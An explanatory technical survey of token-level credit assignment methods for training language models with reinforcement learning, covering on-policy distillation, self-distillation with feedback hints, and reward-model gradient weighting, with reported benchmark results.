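A teacher's disagreement is a poor sign that an answer is wrong. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) measured the average disagreement between a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. This average separated right from wrong answers no better than chance in mathematics, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.49, and only weakly in programming, with an AUC of 0.60. In one wrong answer, the two models disagreed strongly on ordinary words instead of the decisive error. The student had already been trained to match this teacher,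 which may explain why the remaining disagreement was uninformative.

Their method lets the outcome reward decide which answers need correcting. If p is the share of right answers in a group, each token of a failed answer gets its usual GRPO advantage plus

$$\lambda\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\cdot 2\tanh(r_t/2)$$

Correct answers get no such term. λ and γ set how strong the guidance is and how quickly it fades as the group improves. The tanh function keeps any one token from dominating, but it also reduces the contrast between errors and matters of taste. In the example, the reward for the plus sign shrinks from −4.4 to −1.95, while the reward for "Expand" barely changes, from −0.85 to −0.80. The method raised average programming accuracy over GRPO by 1.7 and 1.8 points on two small Qwen3 models. In mathematics, its accuracy was within half a point of GRPO's.

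Scores that track success may still not improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two teachers. One was a version of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and the other was a slightly stronger 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family. Training with the first closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while training with the second brought no improvement. Yet the two teachers' average scores separated the student's right and wrong answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.75. The researchers suggest that the larger model's scores pushed the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

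They also found that the teacher's advantage over the student shrinks late in a long answer. They cut off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had either the student or the teacher continue. The teacher's lead in accuracy was 37 percentage points after the first 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points after 16,000. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because there is less left to change. But it also means that the teacher grades later tokens in answers that it could hardly correct if it took over.

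Another side effect is a loss of variety. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that 18.5% of a teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, but only 6.8% of its student's did. This follows from the reward, which penalizes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't but not for omitting other choices the teacher might make. Where the teacher is uncertain, they add a loss that makes the student cover all of the teacher's likely choices. This raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter student solved within eight attempts by 5 percentage points.

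### The same model with a hint

A stronger teacher isn't always available, especially to developers of the strongest models. Self-distillation instead uses the student as its own teacher, after giving it information it didn't have when it answered. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a version called SDPO. Suppose the model writes a program and a test run returns an error message. The training software adds that message to the prompt and has the model recompute the probabilities of its original tokens. A token's score is its log-probability with the feedback minus its log-probability without it.

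In one example, the model was asked to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote a range that ended at n + 1, which includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." Adding this feedback to the prompt was enough to locate the error without a corrected program, because the tokens that set the end of the range became less likely while most others kept nearly the same probability.

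Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO on a set of recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The team also tested science questions and software-tool tasks, where the only feedback is whether an answer is right. For these, they used one of the model's own correct answers as the hint for its failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO was ahead on biology after five hours of training.

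Hübotter's team also ran a test close to the one missing from the Thinking Machines essay, in which they averaged the scores over each answer and gave every token the average. This still beat GRPO, so part of SDPO's advantage comes from the information in the feedback. Scoring the 100 most likely candidate tokens at each position separately did significantly better, so knowing where to apply the feedback helps too.

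The method needs a model that can make good use of a hint. It did only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it was the latest version of the student, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen copy of the original model and 50.6% for a copy that could drift only a little from the original.

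In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) use only the outcome reward as the hint. They first fine-tune a model on 6,000 examples of revising its own answers. They then give a frozen copy of this model each new answer, followed by one added sentence. The sentence says that the answer is incorrect and the model will start over if the answer was wrong, or that the model will rephrase it if it was right.

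In a comparison of 200 answers, most of the total difference between the copy's and the student's token scores fell on a small fraction of the tokens in wrong answers, but was spread much more evenly in right ones. In one wrong solution, the copy gave lower scores to the tokens of a faulty symmetry argument and higher scores to those of a correct approach using coordinates.

The contrast fits the idea that the scores locate errors, but the two sentences could produce some of it on their own, because a model set up to rephrase a solution may change words throughout. The team also didn't use rollouts to check whether the tokens with large scores affected the result.

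The complete method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on eight math and programming benchmarks from 49.8% to 60.3%, while GRPO raised it to 53.1%. But fine-tuning on revisions had already brought the score to 57.6%, so the token scores added only 2.7 points. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the token scores added 1.2 points of a 10.4-point gain. Their clearer benefit was shorter answers, which were about half as long as after the fine-tuning.

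### When a hint measures success

All these self-teachers measure how a hint changes the probability of a token. Training needs to know how the token changes the probability of success, which is a different quantity. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, a study from Salesforce, give the condition under which a score of this type ranks tokens correctly. Let q₁(v) be the probability of token v among continuations that will succeed, and q₀(v) its probability among those that will fail. Then, by Bayes' rule,

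$$\log \frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)} = \operatorname{logit}(Q_v) - \operatorname{logit}(V)$$

As before, Q_v and V are the success probabilities after and before the token, and logit(p) is the log-odds of p. In the algebra problem, the minus sign has probability 0.2, and the success probability is 0.95 after the minus and 0.10 after the plus. The minus therefore scores +3.9 and the plus −1.2. A choice between synonyms would score zero, so the score behaves as a token-level reward should.

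As with the frozen copy that sees the correct answer, the identity holds only if the probabilities come from one consistent distribution. Probabilities from two prompts with different hints may not meet this condition. One hint may be longer, reveal different numbers or recommend a certain layout, and these differences all change the token probabilities.

A valid score only guarantees that tokens are ranked in the right order. Training weights every change in proportion to its effect on success only if the score at a given position is a constant plus a positive multiple of Q_v. For example, if three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2 but scores of 0, 1 and 4, the order is right but training puts too much weight on the best token.

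Nguyen's team propose three checks to run before using such scores for training. The first is whether the score tracks correctness. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2025. For each answer, a separate language model wrote one helpful hint and one plausible but wrong hint, and the score was the difference between a token's log-probabilities with each hint. Averaged over a whole answer, the score separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.505 (95% confidence interval 0.483 to 0.524). Adjusting for length lowered the AUC to 0.474. A language model that read the same material picked the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, so the hints weren't the problem.

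They also compared the helpful hint with no hint at all. On average, the hint made the tokens of both wrong and right answers less likely. The mean score was −0.050 for wrong answers and −0.033 for right ones.

The second check was whether the hint was specific to the answer being scored. A hint written about one answer may match that answer's wording, so the score can reflect similarity instead of quality. The team therefore scored answers using hints written about other answers to the same problem. Hints about the same answer had an AUC of 0.588, and two kinds of hint about other answers had 0.512 and 0.416, so using hints about other answers didn't produce a useful score.

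The third check is how the training loss uses the score. Nguyen's team subtract the average score of all candidates at each position, which can make a positive score negative. They also found that 57% to 71% of the scores' total weight fell on the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy, and in mathematical text many of these tokens are only choices of wording.

They then added the scores to the outcome reward in five different ways. Accuracies on AIME 2025, averaged over four answers per problem, were:

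| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 64.2 |
| With scores, reduced at low-entropy tokens | 33.9 |
| With scores, extreme values clipped | 27.5 |
| With scores, both changes | 30.0 |
| With scores and a full correction for drift from a reference model | 24.2 |
| With scores and a partial correction for drift | 25.0 |

These scores must have pushed the model in a harmful direction, because uninformative scores should have slowed learning without halving the final accuracy. The helpful hints often included advice on formatting, and the models trained on the scores gave complete answers in the required box more often than the model trained on outcomes alone. The models trained on the scores may have learned presentation from the hints instead of mathematics.

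The near-chance AUC is weaker evidence than the training results. Averaging over a long answer can hide a decisive token's score just as it can hide its loss, so the AUC does not establish Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the scores must also fail for individual tokens. Suppose each answer has 4,000 tokens, one of them decisive. The decisive token scores 0.5 in right answers and −0.5 in wrong ones, the limits the team set for each token's score, and the other scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The AUC would then be about 0.52, within the measured interval, even though the decisive token's score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

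On biology questions, the same first check gave the opposite result. The team trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO, using the correct answer as the hint, and tested it on 50 held-out questions. The scores tracked success well, and training nearly doubled accuracy or better:

| Qwen3-8B | AUC | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without long working | 0.924 | 31.5 | 58.25 |
| With long working | 0.813 | 26.25 | 54.25 |

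The two experiments differ in the model, the subject, the hint and the training method, so they don't isolate the effect of the AUC. A high AUC also doesn't prove that the scores locate errors in the reasoning. If the prompt contains the correct answer, a wrong answer at the end becomes extremely unlikely, and that alone could separate right from wrong answers. On AIME, some of the numbers in the helpful hints were masked, which made it harder to separate answers this way. The two teachers with equal AUCs also had different results, so the check seems useful for rejecting bad scores but not for approving good ones.

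In their paper on input-specific credit, Shen and colleagues explain why scores like these often reward the wrong tokens. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, a token's score equals how much it raises the log-probability of the feedback. Generic text can raise it as much as good reasoning can. In one programming answer, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as high as the choice of algorithm.

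To correct this, they put a different problem in the prompt, keep the answer and the feedback, and compute the probabilities again. A token that remains likely has little to do with the original problem, so the method subtracts a tenth of this second log-probability from the token's score. In the example, this suppressed most of the generic tokens and gave a negative score to a wrong choice of algorithm. The correction gave the best overall results on both models they tested, but it hardly improved on SDPO where SDPO was already strong.

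*Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) limits the damage a bad teacher score can do. The method first sets how much credit or blame each step of an answer gets, without using the hint. It then uses the teacher's scores only to divide that amount among the step's tokens. A bad score can still put the blame on the wrong token within a step, but it can't make a good step count as a bad one.

### Credit for an early choice

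Token scores usually compare the teacher's and student's probabilities at a single position, so they miss choices that make later errors more likely. In the algebra problem, starting with "Expand" lowers the student's chance of success because it often gets the next sign wrong. A teacher that expands brackets reliably may be just as likely to start with "Expand", in which case the word scores zero.

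If the student then learns the correct sign from the teacher's scores, its early choice to expand the bracket no longer matters. If it can't learn the sign, it should avoid that choice, but the scores don't train it to.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can prevent learning altogether. In their example, the student makes two choices and disagrees with the teacher only after one of the two possible first choices. The token-by-token gradient on the first choice is zero, so training never changes it and the expected reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient of the same objective includes the first choice's effect on later disagreement and leads to a reward of 2/5.

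Their method, DistIL, keeps both parts of the gradient. Let H_t be the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at position t. The gradient, averaged over rollouts, is

$$\sum_t \nabla H_t \;+\; \sum_t \Big(\sum_{\tau > t} H_\tau\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first part trains the student to imitate the teacher at each position. The second lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high cross-entropy later. In practice, the team divides the inner sum by the number of later tokens so that long answers aren't penalized for their length.

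Cross-entropy also addresses another weakness of the usual token reward. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a student can get worse by moving towards a better teacher. Suppose three possible answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so its average is 0.4. The teacher gives them 0.5, 0.001 and 0.499, so its average is about 0.5.

The usual reward heavily penalizes the middle answer, because the teacher almost never gives it. In the first small step of an idealized update, about 30% of the probability taken from it goes to the best answer and 70% to the worst, so the average falls. With cross-entropy, the same kind of step moves the student directly towards the teacher's probabilities, which raises the average. (With enough training, both methods would end up at the teacher's 0.5 in this example.)

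After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. The team also trained on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. As expected, GRPO didn't improve the models. DistIL, which had the reference solutions as hints, gave the best results on most of the benchmarks.

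These comparisons change both the loss and the treatment of early tokens, so they don't show how much the second part of the gradient contributes. Thinking Machines had also tried giving tokens credit for later rewards, using a different loss, and found no improvement.

The second part may also be noisy, because cross-entropy isn't zero when the two models agree. It then equals the entropy of their shared prediction, which is high wherever several words would fit. An early token can therefore be penalized for leading to a passage that could be worded in several ways, even if that passage contains no mistake.

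### Weights from a reward model's gradients

When no automatic check can tell whether an answer is good, as with most chat questions, developers often score each whole answer with a reward model. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also use the reward model to weight individual tokens. One backward pass through it shows how the score would respond to a small change in the input at each position. They use this to estimate how much the score would change if another candidate token replaced the one the language model wrote.

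The method combines these estimates with the model's own probabilities into a number d_t for each position. It is positive if making the written token more likely should raise the score. With only two candidates, where p is the probability of the written token and δ its estimated advantage over the other, the formula reduces to

$$d_t = 2p(1-p)^2\,\delta$$

A choice between equally good synonyms has a δ of zero, so its d_t is zero. But d_t is also close to zero for a confident mistake. If δ is −1, a wrong plus sign has a d_t of −0.064 when its probability is 0.8, and only −0.0002 when its probability is 0.99.

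GRPO's advantage A for the whole answer then gets multiplied by a weight for each of the T tokens:

$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

The weights average 1, and the constant τ controls how unequal they are. In the main experiments, no weight could exceed 4. In a bad answer, the largest weights go to the tokens that seem to have harmed it most. But all weights are positive, so a good token in a bad answer still loses some probability. A teacher's score could instead raise that token's probability.

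The team trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, starting from both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, the win rates in per cent were:

| Starting model | GRPO | With token weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 |
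| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 |

The weights added 6% to 9% to the GPU time. The gain on the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the other gains are well above it.

The team shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer to test whether their position mattered. On the Qwen base model, the win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below the 37.4% of plain GRPO. Since both runs used the same set of weights, the benefit must depend on which tokens get the large ones. Shuffling isolates the effect of position much better than comparing a method with a strong teacher to one without.

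The tokens with large weights mostly involved facts and word choice. In one good answer, the word "accurately" got a very high weight where the model corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece". In a bad one, "Google" got a high weight where the model named a search engine without enough evidence. The researchers didn't test the method on mathematics, where it would depend on a reward model whose score changes when a single sign is wrong.
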